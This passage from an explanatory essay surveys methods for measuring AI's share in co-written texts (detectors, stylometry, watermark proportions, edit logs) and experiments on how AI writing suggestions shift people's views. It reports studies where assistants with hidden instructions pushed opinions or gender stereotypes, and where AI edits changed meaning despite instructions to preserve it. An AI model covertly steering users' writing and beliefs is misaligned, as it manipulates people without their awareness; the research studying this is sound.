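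Even 3 bits is more than the manager contributes on average by picking the best of eight drafts. AI developers use a similar procedure, in which a system generates n outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this shifts the probabilities of the possible outputs by at most log n − (n − 1)/n on average, using natural logarithms. For eight drafts, that is 1.74 bits. If one of the drafts is the best the agent could possibly write by the manager's standards, her choice makes that draft eight times as likely to become the final version, which is a shift of 3 bits. But the best of eight drafts is usually not the best possible one, so the average is lower. If she picked at random, she wouldn't shift the probabilities at all, though it would still take 3 bits to say which draft she had picked.

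Her share is small because most of the 400 bits concern the wording. Many readers of the report care only about which of the eight firms it recommends. If we measure only that choice, and all eight firms are equally likely, her 3 bits account for all the uncertainty and her share is 100%.

She could supply up to 60 bits, or 15% of the report's information, by picking one of eight versions of each of 20 paragraphs. She would need at least 100 such choices to supply 300 bits, as much as the prompt for the letter did.

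Xie and colleagues acknowledge that selecting and editing AI output may be a significant creative contribution, which could matter in copyright cases. They also caution against equating informational contribution with creativity or originality, and say that their measure is not a judgement about authorship. These warnings are important because readers could easily take a label such as "75% human" as a measure of creativity, originality or authorship.

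### Scoring ideas instead of words

Newer methods are designed to compare what texts mean instead of how predictable their words are. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for passages with similar meanings. A passage in the final text counts as the AI's if it closely matches something the AI wrote earlier and doesn't match the person's prompt. This method catches paraphrases, but it still credits the person with anything pasted into the prompt.

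*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), a case study on climate change, matches sentences in an AI draft with sentences on the same theme in the experts' final version. Retention measures how much of the AI's material the experts kept. If 80 of the draft's 100 sentences have a match in the final version, retention is 80%. Intervention measures how much the experts added. If 40 of the final version's 120 sentences have no match in the draft, intervention is 33%. A sentence with the main finding counts the same as any other in both measures.

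Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Value Over Language Model*, object to Xie and colleagues' baseline, because even the laziest user has to tell the model what to write. They ask instead what a text adds to what a model would produce from the task description alone. For a news article, the description is the headline, and the method works as follows:

1. A model writes a reference article from the headline.
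2. The model lists the facts in the real article and in the reference, using a fixed format that removes much of the original wording.
3. The model writes new articles from each list, and the researchers calculate how surprising these are given only the headline.
4. The researchers remove facts until the articles based on the real one are no longer measurably more surprising than those based on the reference.

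The score is the fraction of facts that they had to remove. It was 0.7 for an article about the arrest of six military and police officials in Venezuela. The removed facts included the detainees' names and the places of their arrest. The remaining facts included the president's denial that he held political prisoners, which a model could easily guess. The median score was 0.7 for 100 news articles by human writers and 0 for articles that the same model had written from the headlines.

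The method is less reliable when the text comes from a different model. In a test on whole groups of articles, those another model wrote from the headlines scored 0.5, while the human-written ones scored 1.0. Sharma and colleagues attribute this partly to traces of style that survive the extraction. Invented facts would probably raise the score too, for the same reason as random codes. A person who independently works out what the model would have written gets no credit, much as the expert who always agrees with an accurate AI has a ResQu share of 0.

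In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell whether a text's ideas came from a human or an AI. To keep it from relying on style, they trained it on paraphrased outlines of about a million web documents. They had models write texts from human plans of increasing detail. The classifier attributed the ideas to AI in 94.9% of cases when the plan gave only a topic, and in 6.8% when the plan was a full outline. When the plans came from an AI, the rate stayed above 96% at every level of detail.

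People also wrote 50 stories from AI-generated outlines. The classifier attributed the ideas to AI in 68% of these, although people had written every word. Most of the stories it missed had fantasy or speculative elements, and their writers had generally added events or details to the outline.

These percentages are proportions of texts, not shares of any one text. The classifier labels each text either human or AI, and Rajendhran and colleagues concede that this doesn't suit texts whose ideas came from both, which are common in mixed workflows.

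Kim and colleagues' system, which traces requirements back to earlier messages, can also account for the AI's influence on the person's prompts if the whole conversation is available. If a user asks for a shorter introduction because the one in the AI's draft is too long, the system gives the AI some of the credit for that request, whereas Xie and colleagues' measure gives it all to the user. Manual checks found the system's steps over 90% accurate. But it can trace ideas only within the conversation, so an idea the user pastes in from another chatbot still looks like the user's own.

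## Can the finished work, or the record of its making, show who shaped it?

Teachers and editors often receive a text with no prompt and no record of how the writer produced it. Literary scholars have long had the same problem with anonymous works. One of their tools, stylometry, attributes a text to a writer by measuring habits of style. The most useful habits are those writers rarely think about, such as how often they use "the" or "but".

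A well-known method called Burrows' Delta compares how often common words occur in a disputed passage and in each candidate's known writing. It expresses each frequency as a number of standard deviations above or below the average, then averages the gaps between the passage and the candidate. Suppose either the manager or her deputy wrote a paragraph of the supplier report, and we compare only two words:

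| | "the" | "but" | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed paragraph | +1.0 | −0.5 | |
| The manager's writing | +0.8 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| The deputy's writing | −0.6 | +0.9 | 1.5 |

The manager's habits are much closer, so the method attributes the paragraph to her. A real analysis would use a hundred or more words.

This works if the person who chose the small words also made the argument. When an AI system polishes the manager's paragraph, it may change many of the small words but keep her argument. The paragraph's style is then weak evidence of whose argument it is.

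AI editing also leaves different traces from AI writing. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) measured 14 features of style in about 45,000 texts written by either a human or an AI, and in 273,420 AI-edited versions of human texts. The AI-written texts had a more varied vocabulary than the human ones, by two standard deviations on average. AI editing barely changed the variety, and mainly lowered the proportion of content words, such as nouns and verbs, relative to words like "the" and "of".

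An edited text is therefore not simply halfway between a human text and an AI one. Shan and colleagues compared their style features with EditLens, a neural network trained to score how much AI editing a text contains. Each figure below is the probability that a method correctly ranks a random pair of texts, one of each kind. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Kinds of text | 14 style features | EditLens |
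|---|---|---|
| Human and AI-generated | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| AI-edited and AI-generated | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Human and AI-edited | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The traces also depend on the model. The style features identified AI-generated text with 92% accuracy across eight open models, but accuracy was only 82% for Gemini-3-Flash and 79% for GPT-5.4-mini.

Another approach is to infer who shaped a text from the structure of its argument. *Beyond the Final Actor* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a text's creator, who supplies its content and logical order, from its editor, who controls the wording. Its system, RACE, splits a text into clauses and labels the relations between them, such as when one clause elaborates on another or attributes a claim to a source. Human creators used attribution more than AI creators did, and elaboration less. The mix of relations in human texts was closer to that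 in their AI-polished versions (average similarity 0.92, where 1 means identical) than to that in AI-generated texts (0.84).

RACE uses these relations, along with the wording, to sort texts into four classes: human, AI-polished human, AI-generated, and AI-generated but edited to hide its origin. With false alarms held to 1%, it correctly identified about 83% of texts, averaged over the four classes. But the creator in these tests is whoever wrote the first draft, so a person who gives an AI system a detailed plan and has it write the draft would not count, even though she set the logical order.

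### Finding where the AI's passages begin and end

In the simplest mixed text, a person writes the beginning and an AI continues it, so there is one boundary to find. Several projects have built test collections with such texts. One of them, *Mixture of Detectors* (2025), also includes texts in which human and AI segments alternate.

In real collaboration, human and AI wording can be closely mixed. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, had 99 people write essays and scientific texts, some alone and some with a language model, in an editor that logged every change. The researchers kept 362 texts, which averaged 459 words and switched between human and AI wording about 23 times each, or roughly once every 20 words.

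They used the logs to test ten detectors, including the commercial products GPTZero and Pangram. The table gives F1 scores, the measure of accuracy used in the chest X-ray study. Several detectors got fairly high F1 scores by flagging nearly everything as AI.

| What the detector had to flag | Best score | Score for flagging nearly everything |
|---|---|---|
| Texts at least half written by AI | 0.93 | 0.74 |
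| Sentences at least half written by AI | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Longer passages written mostly by AI | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| AI sentences that answer the task or contain a key idea | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The third row covers the boundary task, on which Dycke and colleagues tested only the open detectors. They split each text into six passages at the five points that best fitted the log, so the detectors only had to label the passages. Because each text had 23 real switches between human and AI writing, many of these passages contained both.

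The last row matters most for influence, and there the best detector scored barely higher than simply flagging everything would. The commercial detectors, which did best on whole texts and sentences, scored only about 0.44 because they flagged AI wording whether or not it contained an important idea. Even a detector with a perfect score on this task would miss any key idea that the AI suggested and the person typed.

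### Grading how heavily an AI edited a text

When an AI changes a few words in every sentence, it makes more sense to ask how much it edited than where its passages begin. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, calculate

editing score = scope × intensity,

where scope is the proportion of words that the AI edited and intensity is how much it changed those words on average. Suppose an AI lightly changes 80 words of a 100-word paragraph, with an intensity of 0.25. The score is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. If it instead replaces 25 words with an intensity of 0.8, the score is also 0.2, so the two components are more informative than their product.

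To train the detector, Bao and colleagues matched each human text word by word with its AI-edited version. An unchanged word scores 0 and an inserted word scores 1. A replacement scores higher the more its meaning in context differs from the original word's. The trained detector estimates these scores from the edited text alone.

Given a random edited word and a random unedited word, it ranks them correctly 88.5% of the time. Its scores for whole texts correlate at 0.86 with the scores calculated from the originals. It is much worse at judging how much a particular word has changed, where the correlation is 0.38.

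The detector seems to respond specifically to AI editing. In 86 sets of essays, people's first drafts and their own revisions both averaged a score of 0.011, while AI-edited versions averaged 0.594. Human editing of AI text was harder to recognise. It should lower the score, and did in 97% of cases in one collection but only 67% in another.

A text can get a low score even if the AI's changes were important. If the AI inserts "not" into a 100-word paragraph that recommends signing with Birch, the correct score is 0.01, even though the paragraph now recommends against signing. If it deletes a "not", the correct score is 0, because the method scores only the words that remain. Bao and colleagues warn against using their detector as the sole basis for decisions about authorship or academic misconduct.

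### Estimating the watermarked share

Without a watermark, detectors have to infer AI use from style. A watermark is a statistical pattern deliberately built into a language model's word choices. Someone with the secret key can look for the pattern and try to estimate what fraction of a mixed document carries it.

With a green-red list watermark, a popular design, it is impossible to tell how much of a document is watermarked. The watermark secretly divides the vocabulary into green and red tokens at each step and makes the green ones more likely. Suppose half the vocabulary is green, so that human text is about 50% green, and a document is 60% green. This could mean that 20% of the document carries the watermark and all of that part is green (0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%), or that half of it carries the watermark and 70% of that half is green (0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 50% = 60%).

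A longer document would give a more precise figure than 60%, but we still wouldn't know which explanation is right. For that, we would need to know what share of the tokens in the watermarked part are green. This depends on the probabilities the model gave each token, which a teacher or editor doesn't have. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts*, proved that the watermarked fraction can't be determined under this design without this information.

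They also proved that the watermarked fraction can be determined under some other designs, including the Gumbel-max watermark. The watermark uses the secret key and the preceding tokens to calculate a number between 0 and 1 for every candidate token, and favours candidates with high numbers without changing the overall probabilities. In human text, the chosen tokens' numbers are spread evenly, so 10% are below 0.1. Far fewer are below 0.1 in watermarked text. If only 4% of a document's numbers are below 0.1, a rough estimate of the watermarked fraction is 1 − 4%/10% = 60%.

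This slightly underestimates the fraction, because a few watermarked tokens also have low numbers. Low numbers are more common when the model was more certain of the next token. If it gave two tokens a probability of 50% each, the chosen one's number is below 0.1 only 1% of the time. If it gave one token 99%, this happens 9.7% of the time, almost as often as in human text, because the model chooses that token almost regardless of its number.

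Li, Wen and colleagues corrected for this with samples of fully watermarked text from a comparable model. On continuations of news-like web text, their best estimates were off by about half a percentage point on average at a temperature of 1. At 0.7, where each token is more predictable, the estimates were off by 3 to 8 points.

Estimating the proportion of watermarked text without watermarked samples can require enormous amounts of text. *Sample Complexities of Estimating Gumbel–Max Watermark Proportions* (Chai and Wang, 2026) presents an estimator that needs no such samples. If the model never gives any token a probability above 90%, halving the estimator's guaranteed maximum error takes about 35 times as much text, and the factor is larger if the model ever exceeds that probability. By comparison, halving the error of an ordinary survey takes about four times as many people.

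He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text*, instead calculate a minimum for the share of watermarked tokens. They combined published excerpts and watermarked AI-written analyses into a 5,454-token review of a database failure, then had a model without a watermark lightly edit the analyses. The watermark survived in 36.8% of the tokens, and the method could guarantee with 95% confidence a share of at least 15.9%. The guarantee also covers any passage a reader picks after seeing the evidence, but it is weak for short passages. The highest minimum for any 128-token stretch was 1.6%.

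The minimum applies to tokens that still carry the watermark, which may be fewer than the AI wrote. Here each token's number depended on the previous four tokens, so changing one token could also erase the signal in the next four. A person who rewrites an AI paragraph in her own words removes the watermark even if she keeps the ideas.

### What a log of the writing records

If the person writes in an editor that logs each step, the log shows where each part of the text came from, so nobody has to infer it from the finished work. The best-known early example is CoAuthor, a dataset that Mina Lee, Percy Liang and Qian Yang published in 2022. In 1,445 sessions, 63 writers produced stories and argumentative essays with GPT-3. They could ask for suggestions at any point, then accept one or dismiss them all. The log records each of these choices, along with every insertion, deletion and cursor movement.

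Researchers can calculate several measures from such a log. Suppose a writer requests suggestions ten times and accepts a suggestion seven times, for an acceptance rate of 70%. The accepted suggestions contain 600 characters, of which she later deletes 150, so 75% of the AI's text survives. If the finished essay has 2,000 characters, the AI's share is 450/2,000, or 22.5%. A writer who accepted every suggestion and then deleted most of that text would have a higher acceptance rate and a lower AI share.

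By Dycke and colleagues' count, AI wrote 24% of the tokens in the CoAuthor dataset. *When AI Blurs the Boundaries of Contribution* (Treuillier and Lalanne, 2026) later used the dataset to study how well writers judge their own authorship.

CoAuthor's writers could ask GPT-3 to continue their text but couldn't give it instructions. The editor that Dycke and colleagues built also lets people write prompts and ask for revisions. It logs the prompts, so each token can be labelled by origin (human, AI or mixed) and linked to any instruction that led to it. AI wrote 51% of the tokens in their texts. The log couldn't show where pasted text came from, so they discarded any text with more than 60 characters pasted from outside. Their filtering removed a fifth of the texts.

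Commercial tools have begun to offer similar records. GPTZero sells a product that replays a document's edit history and analyses typing patterns. A page typed at a steady pace without corrections might suggest that a student copied it from another screen, but she might have been copying her own handwritten notes.

A simpler method is to save a copy whenever the text changes hands. In *Who wrote this?*, Zach, an accounting professor, did this for an article he wrote with Claude. He saved 26 versions after the first draft and traced each word in the final version to whoever had typed it. Claude had typed 72% of the words, Zach 26% and an outside editor 2%. He also judged who had caused each of 83 substantive changes between versions, and attributed 87% of them to humans. When he ran the article through Pangram, it reported 18% AI content.

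The 87% probably overstates the human share. Zach classified his own changes, and a change counts as human-caused if he asked for it, even if Claude decided what to write. For example, he asked for a statistic on how closely the people rating some letters had agreed. Claude found three, explained what each measured and recommended against the one already in the draft. Zach accepted Claude's choice and decided where the passage should go. The count also starts after Claude's first draft, which supplied 24% of the final words, so it leaves out any of Claude's decisions in that draft that nobody changed.

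### One passage, several answers

The supplier report can show how much these methods may differ. Suppose the AI agent suggests in the chat that the company could start with a six-month trial, since Birch's delivery record covers only one winter. The manager likes the idea and types it into the report in her own words: "We should try Birch for six months first. They have delivered through only one winter, so we can't be sure of them yet."

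She then asks the agent to make this more formal. It keeps the first sentence and changes the second to "It has delivered through only one winter, so its reliability remains uncertain."

The final passage has 20 words. The agent supplied six of them ("it", "has", "its", "reliability", "remains" and "uncertain"), and the other 14 survive from her version. Here is what each method would give:

| Method | Result |
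|---|---|
| Ideal detector of AI editing | A score of 0.15, if the six words have an average intensity of 0.5 |
| Keystroke log that matches individual words | 70% human, 30% AI |
| Keystroke log that assigns a replaced sentence to whoever replaced it | 40% human, 60% AI |
| Reader with only the report | The manager recommends a trial |
| Reader with the report and the chat | The AI suggested the trial first |

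A real detector would have trouble with a passage this short, so the first row assumes a detector that makes no mistakes. The two keystroke logs contain the same events and differ only in the rule for counting a replaced sentence, which changes the manager's share from 70% to 40%. *LLMTrace* (2025), a collection of texts for training detectors, uses a rule closer to the first. When people edited AI text, it labelled the characters they left unchanged as the AI's.

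The reader with the chat has the most relevant evidence, because the chat shows that the main idea appeared first in the agent's message. But this doesn't establish that the agent caused the recommendation. The manager might have planned to propose a trial before she opened the chat. The agent's suggestion would then have changed nothing, yet every result in the table would be the same. Accounts of work with AI can be hard to judge, even for specialists. In *Who's driving?*, Vintar, Brglez and colleagues asked creative professionals to assess other people's descriptions of working with AI, and concluded that the AI's share is sometimes ambiguous.

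### When provenance is evidence of influence

Detectors, watermarks and keystroke logs all measure provenance. Provenance is good evidence of influence when we want to explain the wording, whoever produced the words also chose them, and the words would not have been there otherwise. Suppose the agent adds an unrequested sentence about Birch's recycling policy, and the manager, who would never have thought of it, leaves it in. The log attributes the sentence to the agent, and the report would have lacked it without the agent. The sentence's inclusion also depended on the manager's decision to keep it, which a log of who typed what doesn't show.

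Provenance is poor evidence if any of these conditions fails. If the manager dictates a paragraph and the agent types it, the agent produced the words but didn't choose them. If she accepts a suggestion that completes the phrase she was already typing, the log attributes those words to the agent, though she would have typed them anyway. If the outcome is the recommendation to run a trial, the number of words each party typed is nearly irrelevant. And if the agent persuades her to cut a paragraph, its influence leaves no words in the report to attribute.

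With a complete log, we can at least tell which counterfactuals are worth asking about. Suppose the log shows that the agent's suggestion appeared at 10:02 and the manager typed her version at 10:04. We can then ask whether she would have recommended a trial without the suggestion. If she had typed her version at 9:50, the suggestion couldn't have caused it, and we wouldn't need to ask. We can also rule out the request for formal wording as the source of the idea, because it came later. We couldn't draw these conclusions from the finished report alone.

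This works only if the log is complete, so it must cover any other chatbot the manager consulted. It must also include every suggestion she saw, even those she rejected, because she may dismiss the agent's wording and use its idea ten minutes later.

Even a complete log can't show what a writer would have written without an AI's suggestion, because we can't replay the writer's steps as we can the AI's. The nearest substitute is an experiment that shows the suggestion to randomly chosen writers and withholds it from the others.

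## How far do AI suggestions change what people write and think?

To find out whether the agent's suggestion led the manager to recommend a six-month trial with Birch, we could compare her with managers who worked without an agent. But the comparison could mislead us if the managers all chose whether to use an agent, because those who chose one might already have been more cautious about new suppliers.

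Random assignment removes this problem. Suppose 200 managers write a report on Birch, and a lottery gives half of them an agent that favours a trial. If 60% of the managers with the agent argue for a trial and 45% of those without it do, the agent's estimated average effect is 15 percentage points. Nobody can observe what the same manager would have written both with and without the agent. But the lottery makes the two groups alike on average in caution, experience and everything else that preceded it, so the reports from the managers without the agent show roughly what the others would have written without it.

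If the other managers had no assistant, the 15-point figure combines the effect of the agent's opinion with the effect of having any help at all. Researchers can isolate the effect of the opinion by giving everyone the same assistant and varying only the view it favours.

### Assistants that take a side

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people in the United States write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote without help. Another 508 used a GPT-3-based assistant with hidden instructions to argue that social media is good, and 491 used the same assistant with hidden instructions to argue that it is bad. When writers paused for about a second and a half, the assistant suggested a continuation in grey, which they could accept word by word.

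Five hundred other people then judged the opinion in each sentence. In the control group, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good and 38% that it is bad. Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), each assistant moved the average post about 0.29, or half a standard deviation, towards its own side. The two groups with assistants therefore differed by nearly 0.6, which only the slant of the suggestions can explain.

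The assistants also affected what people said they believed. In a survey after the writing task, 35% of the control group said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one, less than half as much as the posts did.

Some participants may have accepted suggestions to finish sooner. The posts of people who took less than 160 seconds moved by 0.38, while those of people who took four to six minutes moved by 0.20. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that convenience contributed to the effect but doesn't explain all of it. They are probably right, although they didn't assign writing times at random. Accepting suggestions saves time, so the fastest writers with an assistant would include many who accepted a lot.

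In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues published a follow-up in *Science Advances*. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people in two experiments wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Those who received slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer on a five-point scale to the AI's position than those who didn't.

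Suggestions can also change how people describe others. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026), 123 university students each read a short biography of a recent graduate and wrote a career plan for that person. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. Forty students worked without AI, 41 with a neutral chatbot and 42 with the same chatbot under hidden instructions to steer men and women towards stereotypical jobs. For each plan, the researchers calculated the proportion of sentences describing ambition, independence or achievement instead of warmth and cooperation. The table shows how much higher this proportion was in plans for men than in plans for women.

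| | AI writing alone | Students |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 0.117 |
| Neutral chatbot | 0.019 | 0.032 |
| Biased chatbot | 0.343 | 0.242 |

The gap was 0.324 wider with the biased chatbot than with the neutral one when the AI wrote alone, and 0.210 wider when students wrote with it. About two thirds of the difference between the chatbots carried over into the students' essays, almost entirely because students using the biased chatbot described women as less ambitious and independent. The gap in these students' essays was only 0.125 wider than in essays by students who had no AI, because students without AI also produced a gap. Each student average comes from only about twenty essays, so the gaps in the students' writing and the two-thirds figure are rough.

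Writers' own habits can also limit what an assistant changes. *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024) tested single-word suggestions in an experiment where 414 people wrote stories. Suggestions that went against gender stereotypes sometimes led to more stories that did too, but most stories still followed the stereotypes.

### Awareness and warnings

Most of the writers in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment didn't notice that their assistant favored one view. Only 10% of those who already agreed with that view, and 30% of those who disagreed, said the assistant's suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, even though 86% of the full sentences it suggested supported the view. In the 2026 follow-up, about three quarters of the people who received suggestions also called them reasonable and balanced.

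It is harder to tell whether writers underestimated their assistant's effect on them. About 34% of those who agreed with the assistant, and 20% of those who disagreed, said it had inspired or changed their argument. But the rise from 35% to 45% in the survey could have come from only one person in ten changing their answer, in which case most of those who denied any influence on their opinion would have been right.

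Interviews suggest that people feel in control partly because they can always reject or edit an AI's suggestions. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) replayed the writing sessions of 19 people and asked them what they had been thinking at each step. One participant said he had not been influenced because he had turned some suggestions down. But writers can only reject the suggestions they see, and they don't see the arguments the AI leaves out.

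Warning people about an AI's bias or errors has reduced its influence in some experiments but not others. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that telling participants about the AI's bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shifts in attitudes in the 2026 follow-up. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic policy with ChatGPT, which tried to talk them out of a view that most economists reject. ChatGPT was less persuasive to those who had first read that its training data favoured the political party they opposed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings reduced the bias people picked up from an AI in a simulated medical task.

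These results may be compatible. A person talking with a chatbot knows she is in an argument, and a warning about a political opponent gives her a specific reason to discount the chatbot's claims. A person who accepts half a sentence from an autocomplete tool may not think of it as an argument.

### The AI's words and the writer's own

An assistant can affect a text directly, when its words enter the text, or indirectly, when it changes what the writer believes or thinks about and she then types different words herself. If the agent caused the manager's recommendation of a trial, it did so indirectly.

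Researchers can isolate the direct route by having an AI edit a text after the writer has finished. The writer then has no chance to react, so the AI's words account for the whole change. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) did this in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, using essays that people had written in 2021. Even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections, the AI's edits significantly changed the essays' meaning, as measured with embeddings. People's own revisions had changed it less and in more varied directions. Mehrotra (2026), in *AI tools can quietly shift your opinions*, reports a similar study of social media posts, in which AI tools consistently moved the posts towards one side of a debate even when told to preserve the meaning.

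Bhat and colleagues looked for the indirect route by reanalysing 1,291 of the sessions that Jakesch and colleagues recorded. They sorted the suggestions and essays into twenty topics and separated the words people typed from those they accepted. Each suggestion on a topic was associated with 4.4 more words on that topic in the essay, about 2 of which the writer typed herself. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that she typed something about it by 1.65.

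Some of this may reflect the writer's influence on the suggestions, because the assistant continued what the writer had already typed. Someone who began a sentence about loneliness would get suggestions about loneliness. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is not strictly causal. A safer test would compare only the words that people typed themselves with the favourable and the critical assistant, since people were randomly assigned to one or the other. Even then, a writer who accepts a sentence about loneliness may not bother to type her own, which would hide some of the indirect effect.

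The interviews make the indirect route more plausible. One participant said he wouldn't have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the suggestions. Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Two others disliked the suggestions and argued against them, so the AI influenced their essays even though they rejected its view.

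The 2026 follow-up provides further evidence, because even people who accepted no suggestions moved towards the AI's position. These people are not a random group, but that probably strengthens the finding. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, writers who disagreed with the assistant accepted less from it, so people who accept nothing should start out further from the AI's view than average.

A better design would randomly give some writers suggestions that they can read but not insert. Suppose 45% of managers argue for a trial when they write without the agent, 52% when they can only read its suggestions, and 60% when they can also insert them. Reading then accounts for 7 points of the 15-point increase, and being able to insert the text adds the other 8. Those 8 points could still include indirect influence, because a manager who accepts a sentence may come to believe it and then type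 more that agrees with it. To measure how much of the influence lasts, the researchers could take the agent away and have her write a second report alone.

In the follow-up, according to Digital Watch, slanted suggestions changed people's opinions more than giving them pre-written arguments did. Writing with the suggestions therefore seems to have an effect beyond the information in them. The researchers' explanation is that people partly persuade themselves when they write a view down.

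### Borrowing ideas and borrowing language

Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks*, tried to separate the effect of getting an AI's ideas from the effect of using its language. At Ca' Foscari University of Venice, 360 participants, mostly students, wrote about 150 words on what they would create if they could create something just by thinking. The researchers randomly assigned 212 participants to have access to ChatGPT and 148 to write without AI. They also varied how they paid participants, which made little difference. Four outside raters, who didn't know who had used AI, scored each text for creativity from 1 to 10.

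The texts averaged 5.70 without access to the AI and 6.11 with it, a difference of 0.41. Atzori and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.30 after adjusting for text length and a few personal characteristics. The unadjusted difference may be the better estimate, because people with access also wrote longer texts, and adjusting for length can remove part of the AI's effect.

About 23% of the people with access to ChatGPT never sent it a message, and they scored no better than people without access. If unused access has no effect, the average gain of 0.41 points comes entirely from the 77% who used it, and their average gain is 0.41/0.77 = 0.53 points. The assumption is reasonable in this experiment because people who send no messages see no AI text. It would be a bad assumption for autocomplete, where writers read suggestions they don't accept.

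Atzori and colleagues then looked only at the people with access. Those who asked ChatGPT for an idea scored 0.43 points higher than those who didn't, after adjusting for their other use of it. Asking for an idea was associated with a 0.308 increase in the similarity between the final text and ChatGPT's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a one-point increase in similarity with a score 0.870 points higher. Multiplying the two gives 0.27, the part of the 0.43-point difference associated with similarity. The remaining 0.16 was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the researchers conclude that asking for ideas helps mainly because people then use the AI's language.

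However, the lottery decided only who had access. Participants chose whether to ask for ideas and how much of the answers to use, and those who asked for ideas and used them may have differed from the rest in other ways. The similarity score also can't show who had an idea first. If a student tells ChatGPT that she would create a cure for loneliness, its answer will repeat her idea, and her final text will resemble the answer. And because the score compares words, an idea that she took from ChatGPT and completely rewrote would raise the score only a little. To find out what the ideas contribute, researchers could randomly give some people an AI that offers ideas and others one that only edits.

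AI may also weaken the link between a writer's ability and her result. In the experiment, a test of how widely people's thoughts range predicted creativity scores for those who wrote without AI, but not for those who wrote with it. However, the estimate for the group with AI is very imprecise, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Do the texts become more alike?

When many people use the same assistant, its influence may be easier to see across all their texts than in any one of them. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha tested this in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each person wrote three short essays, about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers gave 65 of them, chosen at random, autocomplete suggestions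 from GPT-4o, which was not instructed to favour either culture.

The average embedding similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic was 0.48 without AI suggestions and 0.54 with them. The usual significance tests overstate the certainty of this increase because they treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent, when only 118 people wrote them. But a separate test also found the two groups' writing more alike with AI. A classifier trained to identify a writer's country was right 90.6% of the time without AI and 83.5% with it. For the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 55% of the time, so the emails written with AI revealed very little about where their writers lived.

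With AI suggestions, the Indian writers' texts came closer to what Americans wrote unaided, while the reverse effect was about half as large. This may be because the most common suggestions included pizza and sushi for the favourite food and Christmas for the festival. Grammar correction doesn't seem to explain the convergence, because the suggestions reduced errors about equally in both groups.

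Larger studies find the same pattern without assigning assistants to writers. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 880,000 texts and found that rewriting by language models reduced the variance in writing complexity by 21–50%. It also found that the core content survived, whereas Abdulhai and colleagues found that even light edits changed the meaning. Both could be right, because an edit can keep every main point of an essay and still soften its conclusion.

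Abdulhai and colleagues also found that people who used an AI extensively produced nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the question. This may partly reflect who the heavy users were, since people without a firm opinion have more reason to let an AI write the essay.

### From a group to one writer

These experiments measure average effects, but a dispute about credit or blame usually concerns one person. Suppose again that 60% of managers with the agent and 45% of those without it argue for a trial. One manager had the agent and argued for a trial. The chance that she would not have argued for one without the agent is called the probability of necessity, a probabilistic version of the but-for test.

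The experiment can't give this chance exactly, because it doesn't show how individual managers would have acted in the other group. There are four kinds of manager, and the following two mixtures would both produce 60% and 45%:

| Would argue for a trial | Fewest changed by the agent | Most changed by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| With or without the agent | 45% | 5% |
| Only with the agent | 15% | 55% |
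| Only without the agent | 0% | 40% |
| In neither case | 40% | 0% |

At most 45% of the managers would argue for a trial both with and without the agent, because only 45% do so without it. At least 5% would, because 60% and 45% add up to 105%, so the two groups must overlap. Of the 60% who argue for a trial with the agent, between 15/60 = 25% and 55/60 = 92% therefore do so only because of it.

In general, if a proportion p argue for the proposal with the assistant and q without it, then

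max(0, p − q)/p ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p, 1 − q)/p.

Tian and Pearl showed in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000) that nobody can narrow these bounds without another kind of data or further assumptions. Running the same experiment on a million managers would give more exact values of p and q, but the range would stay the same.

To get a single number, we can assume monotonicity, which here means that the agent never dissuades a manager who would otherwise have argued for a trial. That leaves only the first mixture, in which the probability is 25%. But the two interviewees who argued against their suggestions show that people sometimes react this way. If the agent dissuaded 5% of managers, it must have persuaded 20% to produce the same averages, and the probability would be 20/60 = 33%.

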